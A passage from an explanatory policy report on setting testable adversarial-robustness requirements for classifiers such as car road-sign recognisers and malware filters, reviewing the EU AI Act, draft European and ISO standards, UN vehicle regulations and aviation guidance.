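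| Retesting | After any change to the model, camera or map, after a relevant new attack, and at least once a year |

The 40 metres allow 30 for braking and 10 for delays. Even with no misses, the developer needs about 30,000 approaches to unaltered signs and 60 to each altered sign to meet the confidence level. Another requirement has to limit false stops, because a car that stopped at every junction would satisfy this requirement.

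The next table gives imaginary results for one car under four threat models, judged against the same illustrative thresholds.

| Threat model | Imaginary result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | No misses in 30,000 approaches | Pass |
| Stickers, with no access to a car of this model | No misses in 60 approaches to each altered sign | Pass |
| Stickers, with a car of this model to practise on | 21 misses in 60 approaches to the most effective sign | Fail |
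| A false stop sign where there is no junction | Not tested | None |

The developer passes under the second threat model, but that model is hard to defend because anyone can rent a popular car, as Wang and colleagues did, and test stickers on it. A developer who assumes that attackers will not do this should have to justify the assumption.

The choice of level can also change whether a system passes. If the map already contains the stop sign, the car may stop even though the stickers made its recogniser misread the sign. The car would then pass a test of the whole system while its recogniser failed a test of the model alone. Passing the car is fair if the map is current, so the requirement has to cover the map's accuracy as well.

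### A requirement for an email malware filter

Malware filters usually have several layers, so it is especially important to specify whether robustness is measured for one layer or for the whole filter. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built a filter with three layers. The first looks for the signatures of known malware, the second is a model that examines a file without running it, and the third is a model that examines what the file does in an emulator. They argue that testing one layer alone can underestimate the filter's robustness, because another layer may stop an attack that fools the tested one, or overestimate it, because an attacker can concentrate on the files that get past every layer.

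They compared attackers who knew nothing about the system, only the signatures, only the second layer's model, or both the signatures and the model. Better-informed attackers evaded the filter more effectively. To save time, some versions of the filter skipped the emulator whenever the second layer was confident in its verdict. These versions were easier to attack because a file that the second layer confidently classified as harmless never reached the emulator.

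With every number illustrative, a requirement for a mail service could read:

- The complete filter blocks at least 95% of working malicious attachments, and no more than 0.1% of harmless ones.
- It does so against an attacker who knows the signatures and the second layer's model, can alter a file in any way that keeps it harmful, and can send 500 test files to an account of their own.
- The evidence reaches 95% confidence, which allows at most 38 misses in 1,000 independently chosen altered files.
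- If the filter misses either threshold, the service sends every attachment of the affected type to the emulator until it has retrained the models.
- The service repeats the test monthly and after every update.

The requirement also has to specify how to handle a file that crashes the analysis. Ponte and colleagues excluded such files from their tests to avoid distorting the comparison. But a mail service must either deliver or withhold them, and an attacker might produce them on purpose.

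If the threat model assumed the attacker knew only the signatures, the same filter might pass easily. That assumption would be unsafe for a company that also installs the second layer's model on customers' computers, where an attacker could extract it.

### Who sets the threshold

Hawkins and colleagues suggest deriving the acceptable level of risk from an existing system, from established standards, or from the views of experts and users. For vision, the obvious existing system is a person. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that a change to an image should not affect a model's decision if it does not affect a human's. They had about 2,000 people try to recognise cars in images with eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise. On their 0-to-1 scale of visible change, people could still recognise cars with frost up to 0.84.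 Up to that level, a model's accuracy must be no lower than on the original images.

Unlike a conventional ε, this gives a reason for the size of the changes it allows, and it allows much larger ones. But the experiment did not include changes chosen to fool a model. If the principle were extended to attacks, a car would have to read every altered sign that drivers can still read. Other road users could reasonably want this, but no amount of testing could confirm it. Comparison with people helps little for malware, because people can't judge a file by looking at its bytes.

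A threshold based on tolerable risk needs an estimate of how often attacks happen. Suppose society would accept one attack-caused miss in 10 million approaches to stop signs. If one approach in a million is to a sign with hostile stickers, the threshold can allow the stickers to succeed 10% of the time. If one approach in 10,000 is to such a sign, it can allow only 0.1%. Nobody has a good estimate of this frequency, and it could rise quickly once an attack is known to work, so the method is more reliable for natural conditions such as fog than for attacks.

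For a malware filter, the attacker's cost is a better basis for the requirement, because most malware authors want to make money. The requirement could demand that evasion take a certain number of queries or days of skilled work. A published tool can sharply lower the cost, so the filter should be tested again whenever one appears. This basis is weaker for cars, since someone who wants to cause a crash may not care whether the attack is profitable.

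Schnitzer and colleagues recommend that experts in AI, safety and the relevant field set thresholds together. They warn that a threshold for one component can create false confidence if its effect on the whole system is unclear. These experts can work out the effects of a given error rate, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk pedestrians should bear. The developer also gains from a lenient threshold. For a car, a public authority should therefore set the tolerable risk, the developer should derive the figures for each component, and independent reviewers should check the derivation. A mail service has a better claim to set its own threshold, because customers tell it when it blocks their attachments and it can change the setting the same day.

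## The EU AI Act and the standards for testing robustness

The EU's AI Act of 2024 will oblige the makers of some AI systems to protect them against adversarial examples. It leaves details such as the perturbation budget, the test and the acceptable failure rate to technical standards, but by early December 2026 no standard on robustness or cybersecurity had the legal status to set them.

### What Article 15 requires

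Under Article 15, a high-risk AI system must be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks to an "appropriate level", and its performance must stay consistent over its whole lifecycle. The duty falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops or commissions a system and sells it under its own name.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may use backups and other redundancy to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change what a system does by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples, poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

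The Act therefore uses "robustness" more narrowly than researchers do. Nolte and colleagues explain that accidental disturbances fall under robustness in paragraph 4, and deliberate ones under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. For example, paragraph 4 applies if dirt on the lens makes a face-recognition camera confuse two people, while paragraph 5 applies if one of them wears glasses printed with a pattern designed to cause the confusion. The cause may not be obvious afterwards, because adversarial damage can look like ordinary wear, as it did on the traffic signs that Irshad and colleagues generated.

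The word "appropriate" in Article 15 leaves the provider to judge what level of protection to provide, which solutions suit the circumstances and risks, and whether to take measures against a particular kind of attack. A provider could reasonably take no measures against adversarial examples for a camera that outsiders can't reach. Article 15 does not settle whether a provider could skip adversarial training because it reduces clean accuracy too much, or detect attacks without trying to prevent them.

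Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider tested the system. Buyers can then compare products, provided the providers tested them in similar ways.

### Which classifiers count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A classifier that looks for tumours in scans can qualify this way. Annex I also lists the laws on road vehicles and aircraft, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for those products to the rules of each sector, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a car's road-sign classifier.

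Several of the sensitive uses of AI listed in Annex III can involve cameras, including recognising faces at a distance, watching for cheating in exams, and acting as a safety component in road traffic or other critical infrastructure. A system that closes a road tunnel when its cameras detect a fire could count as such a component. However, the heading on biometrics excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The face check in the Shanghai tax fraud had this purpose, so Article 15 would probably not apply to a European equivalent.

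Most malware filters also fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Critical infrastructure is the heading most likely to cover them, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. Recitals explain a law and are not strictly binding, though Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Court of Justice treats them as highly authoritative. A filter that only screens a power company's email for malware is therefore unlikely to be high-risk. A program that both detected intruders and shut down a turbine might be high-risk, because its purpose would not be solely cybersecurity.

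The Act's rule on adversarial examples therefore does not cover many of the classifiers that attackers most often try to evade. Antivirus software falls under a separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets general security requirements for digital products.

Article 15 does not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, these rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2028. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment did not change or clarify the underlying obligations.

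### Objections to the wording

Besides the mismatch in vocabulary, Nolte and colleagues identify three problems with Article 15. The Act's requirements apply to whole systems, while most research evaluates models. The Act requires accuracy without explaining accuracy's role in measuring robustness or cybersecurity. It also does not define "lifecycle" or "consistent" performance.

Judging whole systems is defensible, because the harm comes from what the whole system does, but it makes a model's robust accuracy score only indirect evidence of compliance. The lack of a definition of "consistent" is harder to defend. The Android malware detectors that McFadden and colleagues followed became far less effective over three years, even though the researchers did not attack them. Without a definition, the provider of a high-risk system that declined like this might have to retrain it regularly, or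 might only have to warn buyers.

Nolte and colleagues also find a conflict with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts both accidental and deliberate events as cyber threats, while the AI Act limits cybersecurity to deliberate attacks. Yet the AI Act accepts a certificate under the older law as evidence that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate based mainly on protection against accidents should therefore be weak evidence that a system meets paragraph 5, and someone will have to check what each certificate covers.

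Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, object that Article 15 sets objectives without metrics or thresholds. They argue that a provider has to specify both "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first is the aspect of performance that must stay stable. A filter that chooses videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop's camera system might tolerate false alerts to catch most shoplifters. An attack that doubled the false alerts would matter much less to this shop than one that hid shoplifters, though both could lower accuracy by the same amount.

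The second is the set of disturbances that the system must withstand. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this set depends on the use, the data and the type of model, so no general standard can list it for every product. They propose general standards for shared principles and terms, and more specific standards for each sector. A regularly updated collection of tests and good practice would support both kinds of standard, and providers could contribute to it.

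This fits the evidence from cars and malware, where the relevant attacks have little in common. But sector standards would take time. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that a European standard takes six years on average, which the Commission, the EU's executive, hopes to reduce to four. The shared collection could change faster, but it would not be binding, and providers would have an incentive to propose tests that their own products pass. Tamponi and colleagues also define robustness in terms of small changes to the input, a definition that does not suit attacks using a rewritten program or a large printed sign.

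### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The Act relies on harmonised standards to turn its general duties into technical requirements. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the parts of the law the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does not must show compliance another way.

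The candidate standard for paragraph 5 is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from two European standards bodies, numbered prEN 18282. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five threats named in the Act. For a face-recognition camera at a border, the provider might use adversarial training to prevent attacks, and the system might check faces for printed patterns to detect them. The system could respond by sending the traveller to an officer, and the provider could resolve the problem by retraining the model. A control limits the consequences of attacks over time. For example, the operator might require a passport check before the camera can open a gate.

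The draft defines adversarial examples more narrowly than the Act does. The Act describes them as inputs designed to make the model err, whatever the size of the change. CEN-CENELEC define one as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Read literally, the draft's definition excludes a sticker covering a fifth of a sign and includes an accidental speck of dirt. The draft's definition of model evasion has no size limit, and the clauses on measures cover both terms, so a careful provider would still consider large changes, though one looking for the cheapest test could cite the narrower definition.

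About a page of the draft covers adversarial testing, with headings on identifying the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and making assumptions about what the attacker knows. Other clauses cover red-team testing, the events that should trigger a test, and acceptance criteria. A provider that followed the draft would have to consider the threat model, the threshold and retesting, all of which a testable requirement needs.

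However, the clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which is too short to set thresholds for individual kinds of product. Providers will presumably have to set their own. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance with the Act, without an outside body. The same company could then choose the attacks, set the pass mark and decide whether its system passed.

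The draft also allows a provider to replace techniques that are not "reasonably attainable" with other measures, as long as it justifies this in its technical documentation. This helps when adversarial training would make a model unusable, but providers could also use it to avoid techniques they could reasonably apply if authorities don't read the justifications closely.

Finally, the draft states that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks and aims only for proportionate protection in line with the state of the art. This is realistic because no known defence stops every attack. But a provider could follow the standard in full and still sell a camera that someone soon learns to fool, which limits what a buyer can infer from compliance.

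### Standards still in preparation

prEN 18282 entered the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026. The CEN-CENELEC catalogue lists its planned publication date as 12 January 2027.

The quality management standard EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the remaining steps could take. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reports that the draft failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the standard as published. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that it has become the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. The process took about ten months from the failed vote. If prEN 18282 took equally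 long from January 2027, the Commission would cite it that November, a few weeks before the first deadline.

EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which covers a provider's quality management, so it does not help with adversarial examples.

The standard on robustness is further behind. In February 2026, according to ETUC, a working group was about to send the Commission a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. The standards bodies have since reorganised the series, so that Part 2 covers transparency, and accuracy and robustness have their own projects, Parts 4 and 5. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for robustness, and DIN gives the same date for accuracy.

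The new projects may reuse the earlier text instead of starting over. Some listings still use the old title. DIN, for example, lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a summary that describes transparency, so anyone who orders that draft for its robustness tests will probably get the wrong document.

The Commission originally asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC assigned six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated disputes among the experts over working methods and who may take part. Outsiders have also complained, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development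 of EU standards for AI* (2026) records one such request, made on 27 November.

These disputes matter because a standard for face-recognition systems affects people who will never buy one. When a committee decides which attacks a provider must test for, it also partly decides how much risk those people bear.

In January 2026 ETSI, a telecommunications standards body, released EN 304 223, a European standard that sets basic security requirements for AI systems, including those that use deep neural networks. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes its 13 principles, which cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on a British code of practice, and a companion document on assessing compliance was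 still in development. A provider can use EN 304 223 to organise its security work, but the standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

| Standard | Subject | Stage | Harmonised under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in 2026 | Yes, for Article 17 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 | No |
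| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 | No |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI systems | Published in January 2026 | No |

### Proofs and statistics in ISO/IEC 24029

A provider can find methods for measuring robustness in ISO/IEC 24029, an international series of standards on neural networks. Few other standards deal with the subject so directly. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) collected 886 published and draft standards for a project on safety-critical AI and chose only the first two parts of this series for detailed study.

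Part 1 is an overview of methods, and Tamponi and colleagues consider it highly generic. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. According to *PWI NWIP adoption of ISO/IEC 24029-2*, from the British standards body BSI, Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage these methods. BSI explains that they are useful because nobody can test every input, and results on some inputs may not represent the others. A proof can cover every input in a region, but someone must first define the region and the correct behaviour within it.

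Part 3 covers statistical methods, which estimate robustness from a sample of inputs. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), was open for ballot until 27 April 2026. It repeats the definition of robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which Schnitzer and colleagues found unusable, but gives a much more specific procedure.

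The organisation first describes the system's intended domain of use and lists the disturbances it should withstand. It chooses metrics and thresholds and justifies them in writing. It then tests each disturbance separately where possible, as well as meaningful combinations, such as fog at dusk. After release, it repeats the tests on fresh data, more often if the risks are high. It should also check whether moving the network to different hardware has changed its behaviour, since a chip that stores numbers less precisely can alter the outputs.

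This is a sensible procedure for fog and worn lenses. The draft is right not to impose one threshold on every product, because an error rate that is tolerable in a photo album could be disastrous in a border camera. But two companies could test identical cameras against different thresholds and reach opposite verdicts, and both would have followed the draft if they justified their choices.

One of the draft's main measures of robustness is the drop in performance between normal and disturbed conditions, with a smaller drop counting as more robust. Suppose camera A classifies 98% of clear images and 88% of foggy ones correctly, while camera B classifies 75% and 70% correctly. Camera B would count as more robust because its accuracy drops by 5 percentage points, against 10 for camera A, even though it makes two and a half times as many errors in fog. With a threshold of 6 points, camera B would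 pass and camera A would fail. A provider therefore needs a minimum accuracy in each condition as well as a limit on the drop.

Another method in the draft estimates the probability that a disturbance will cause an error and compares it with a critical level. This probability is a poor measure of the risk from attacks because attackers do not choose disturbances at random.

### The clause on adversarial attacks

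The draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness suggests calculating how often the network misclassifies inputs under a fixed maximum perturbation, and gives example methods for creating the perturbations. Both sentences use "can", which in an ISO standard expresses a possibility, while "shall" expresses a requirement. An organisation could therefore follow this clause without running any attack.

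The clause does not specify whether the misclassification rate should include inputs that the model already got wrong without an attack. In the earlier example of 100 signs, an attack fooled the model on 38 of the 95 it had classified correctly. The rate is 43% if it includes the 5 signs that the model already got wrong, and 40% if it does not. The clause also does not specify how to measure the perturbation or how large the maximum should be, and a provider can make almost any classifier look robust by choosing a small enough maximum.

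The choice of attack matters at least as much. The clause names the Fast Gradient Sign Method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, and Projected Gradient Descent, the repeated search that Mądry and colleagues used. It presents the two as interchangeable, although networks trained to resist the one-step attack can fail against stronger ones. The clause's third example, mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how a network works internally, not an established way of making adversarial examples.

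The clause does not call for adaptive attacks, which testers design for the particular defence. This omission is serious because a provider could in good faith report a good result after using only older attacks, like the 15 that the Android malware detector withstood before Jafari and Shameli-Sendi defeated it. The clause also does not specify how much the attacker knows, how many queries the attacker may send or how long the testers should keep trying.

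A fixed maximum perturbation poorly describes attacks that use stickers or rewritten malware, and it has no obvious meaning for attacks that use a pulsing lamp or a printed command. The measure also applies to one input at a time, so it does not show whether a camera system will recover on the next frame or whether another component will catch the error.

An organisation can use the rest of the draft to make up for some of this. When it lists the disturbances its system should withstand, it could include stickers up to a stated size, photographed from several distances, and set a separate threshold for them. It could also hire an independent team to design the stickers. The draft permits all of this, but a provider that tests only small changes to pixels can also comply, as long as it documents and justifies that choice.

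## Rules for road vehicles, aircraft and medical devices

From August 2028, the AI Act's duty to protect against adversarial examples will apply directly to many medical devices, but not to cars or aircraft. For cars and aircraft, the Act only tells the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed rules under each sector's own laws. Those rules need not repeat Article 15's list of attacks, so a carmaker has to look elsewhere for its obligations on altered road signs.

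Some sector rules are laws that a manufacturer must meet before it can sell a product. Others are voluntary standards or guidance, though a regulator may accept compliance with them as evidence that a product meets the law.

### Which standard covers an altered road sign

Car engineers work largely to voluntary standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which divide dangers by their cause.

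ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera with a loose cable. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. Higher-rated hazards require a stricter development process.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns harm from a system that works as designed but meets a situation its design can't handle, such as low sun blinding a camera. Engineers reduce the risk from known dangerous conditions and test to find unknown ones.

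Under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, engineers work out what an attacker could do to a vehicle's electronic systems, how much harm would follow, and how much time, skill, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attack would take.

None of the three standards covers stickers on a stop sign well. ISO 26262 barely applies because nothing in the car has broken. ISO 21448 addresses weaknesses such as misreading a sign that any driver can read, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attackers, but it deals with the vehicle's electronics and their interfaces, and someone with stickers never touches or connects to the car. The safety and security teams can therefore each leave the problem to the other, the safety team because the damage was deliberate and the security team because nobody broke into anything.

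The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), partly fills this gap. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. A misread road sign is an output insufficiency whether rust or stickers caused it, but the document's published scope does not mention attackers. The contents list of ISO's final draft includes a clause on metrics and "threshold design", which suggests that it helps developers set their own thresholds. ISO already lists the document for revision.

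Safety engineering and security engineering can also rank the same danger very differently. Suppose fog affects 1 in 100 approaches to a stop sign, and hostile stickers affect 1 in a million. A safety analysis based on frequency would rank the stickers far below the fog. A security analysis based on how hard the attack is could rank them near the top, because Wang and colleagues made a popular car miss a stop sign with stickers they had designed on public detectors, without using that car.

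The perception team should be responsible for handling altered road signs, because the useful remedies are a better classifier, checking signs against the map and more cautious driving. Encryption and access controls don't protect against a sticker on a sign. But the perception team needs the security engineers to supply the threat model, since it can't predict from past driving records what an attacker will try next.

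### UN Regulation 155

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, is the binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity in the EU, Japan and many other countries. The US is not a party to the 1958 treaty on which the regulation is based.

A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a system for managing cybersecurity. It then needs approval for each type of vehicle. To get approval, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds and test the protections. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer has ignored a threat on the regulation's list or has not tested enough. After approval, the manufacturer reports at least once a year on new attacks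 and on whether its protections still work.

The list of threats does not include altered signs. These are the nearest entries:

| Listed threat | Listed protection | Value against stickers on a sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages, for example from other vehicles or navigation satellites | Check that each message is authentic and unaltered | None, because a road sign carries no digital signature |
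| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | None, because the attacker needs no remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | None, because the sign is outside the car |
| Tampering with systems that monitor the vehicle | Access controls, and comparison of data from different sources | Some, if the car compares signs with a map |

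The third entry comes closest, with UNECE's example of a magnet used to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The sensor and the software both work, but the attacker has changed what the sensor detects, just as a sticker changes what a camera sees. However, the matching entry in the table of protections mentions only manipulated hardware, and its remedy is to control access to the vehicle.

The list is only a minimum, however, because the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another protection if a listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. Researchers have been publishing attacks on road signs since 2017, so a company whose cars act on signs would struggle to call the risk irrelevant. It might argue that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and that a sign is neither. The magnet is a good counterexample,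 because it also works by changing what a component senses.

Regulation 155 therefore implies a duty to consider adversarial signs, but enforcement depends on an approval authority raising the matter. The regulation requires "appropriate and sufficient" testing but sets no maximum success rate for attacks, though authorities may set one. Before an authority first grants approvals under its chosen methods, it must share those methods with other authorities through a secure database, in enough detail to show the minimum performance levels it has adopted. Buyers and researchers would not normally see any figure an authority had set for altered signs.

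### Driverless vehicles in the EU

The EU has had a binding rule for driverless vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers could sell up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, for specific uses. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds the technical requirements needed to lift that limit for cars that park themselves in car parks.

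These cars may drive at up to 30 km/h and may rely on equipment in the building, including markers for determining their position. If a car relies on information from outside, the "availability, compatibility and security of such information shall be ensured". A covered or replaced marker would seem to break this rule. Of these vehicle rules, this one comes closest to covering altered road signs, because it protects something outside the car. A manufacturer could argue that the clause is meant for data sent by radio, and the text does not settle this.

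None of the listed tests uses an altered marker. One test places the smallest person the system is designed to detect in up to eight positions, including behind a curve and at the top and bottom of ramps. The manufacturer specifies that person's size. The approval authority sets the criteria for passing and may ask for further scenarios within the operational design domain. It could therefore ask for a test with altered markers but does not have to, so authorities in two countries could decide differently about the same car.

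The Commission adopted the amendment under the provision that is meant to make the AI Act's requirements apply to vehicles. In March 2026 the Commission did not yet have to take those requirements into account, and the amendment's recitals do not mention the AI Act.

### UN Regulation 185

The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

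Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, falls under a 1998 treaty that includes the US. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country in that treaty then decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of such a text.

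According to UN News, the main duties require a manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. They also require the manufacturer to show in a safety case that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, use credible test environments, monitor and report on its vehicles after sale, and fit a data recorder. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

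In its comments on the January draft of the parallel text, Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes requirements to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, obey traffic rules within the operational design domain, and bring the vehicle to a safe condition when it can't continue. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, quotes the same draft's general standard as performance "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

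That standard implies some adversarial robustness, since a careful driver stops at a stop sign with stickers on it. How much it implies depends on whether an authority applies it to each situation or to driving as a whole. Suppose human drivers miss 100 stop signs in every million approaches. A driverless car misses 10 in a million unaltered signs and every sign with stickers meant to fool it, which account for one approach in a million. In total it misses about 11 signs in a million, roughly a ninth as many as human drivers. It is better than a person on average but worse at the altered signs, where almost every human driver would stop.

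Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation both object that the human benchmark lacks objective criteria, but they want different remedies. Consumer Reports wants safety cases to be independently assessed, so that they don't become unreviewed statements by the manufacturer. The Alliance wants measurable tests based on scenarios, and argues that judging a company's procedures remains subjective even with outside review. A test scenario with altered road signs, designed by an independent team, would meet both concerns.

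The industry group also objects to a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no system can avoid every collision, for example when something obscures its sensors. It prefers a test of unreasonable risk. That test is fair when a child runs out from between parked cars, but when someone has altered a sign, it would let a manufacturer argue that the attack was too rare to matter, even if the weakness was well known and cheap to fix.

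Every vehicle type that Regulation 185 covers also falls under Regulation 155, so manufacturers of driverless cars must also carry out the cybersecurity risk assessment it requires. They have more reason to include altered signs in that assessment, because no driver is there to notice a sign the car has missed.

How authorities will check compliance is still unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the forum may adopt guidance on both texts in March 2027. A UK paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

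In the US, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs's list of possible chapters includes safety cases, testing and roadworks, but not cybersecurity. The public seems to want something more definite than voluntary guidance. In a Consumer Reports survey, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" to ensure that driverless vehicles detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver does.

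### An AI management system and end-to-end models

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to a UNECE working group. According to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs, carmakers would have procedures for handling data, developing and checking models, controlling changes and monitoring vehicles in use. These would supplement their existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The proposal would regulate AI through a company's organisation instead of through technical requirements, and would not require AI tests for particular products or renewed approval each time a model changes.

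The practical argument for the Dutch proposal is that carmakers update software often, and a test written into a treaty would soon be out of date. But a retrained model can misclassify an altered sign that the previous version classified correctly. Under the proposal, the manufacturer could repeat its adversarial tests after each change, without having to show the results to anyone outside the company before releasing the update. So far the proposal is a presentation by one country, and UNECE has not adopted it.

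The same month, Japan asked UNECE's experts to consider end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Such a system may have no separate output for road signs, so testers can't count how often it reads them correctly and can only observe whether the car stops. This is another reason to write requirements for the whole vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that these systems depend less on detailed maps. That makes them cheaper to deploy, but it could remove one of the few independent checks on a sign.

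### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already requires makers of large aeroplanes to protect their systems from "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". This covers malware and forged data, but the usual definition leaves out physical attacks. It arguably excludes repainting a runway marking to mislead a landing camera, much as the car standards leave a gap for stickers on road signs.

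EASA's proposals on AI go further but are not yet binding. Its concept paper on machine learning is guidance, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), applicants following the concept paper should give measurable limits on how far performance may differ on new data, check the model against a formal specification, and provide evidence that it is stable and robust across the entire operational design domain, including rare and extreme cases. A model is stable if a small change in the input does not cause a disproportionate change in the output. Under the concept paper, statistical testing alone is insufficient.

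Those demands imply resistance to adversarial examples, because a model is not stable if a small, deliberately chosen change to its input can flip its output. The concept paper separately calls for applicants to identify security threats that machine learning introduces. It leaves applicants to propose the size of the changes and the acceptable error.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly writing the industry standard meant to support such approvals, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. Christensen and colleagues still call it forthcoming. They report that developers have shown some machine-learning systems, including a runway-sign classifier, to be compatible with existing methods up to level C. Levels A and B, which cover functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, need methods designed for AI.

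Christensen and colleagues propose one such method for systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. The correct advice for every situation on a grid of distances, angles and times already exists in a table, but the full table is too large for current aircraft computers. A small neural network can reproduce most of it. The developers compare the network with the table at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong:

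output(x) = the stored answer, if x is in the list of known errors; otherwise the network's answer

If the grid had a million points and the network were right on 97% of them, the aircraft would have to store the correct answers for the other 30,000. The combined system would then give the correct advice at every grid point. Christensen and colleagues say in one place that EASA requires this full accuracy on the grid, and in another that it exceeds EASA's requirements. The second description fits the concept paper better, because the paper's limits on error would be unnecessary if it required perfection.

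This is a strong result for a system with a few numerical inputs, but it does not apply to camera images, because no one has a table of correct answers for every possible picture of a runway. The guarantee also assumes that the inputs are accurate. If an attacker made another aircraft appear to be in the wrong place, the system would give the correct advice for that false position.

### Medical devices

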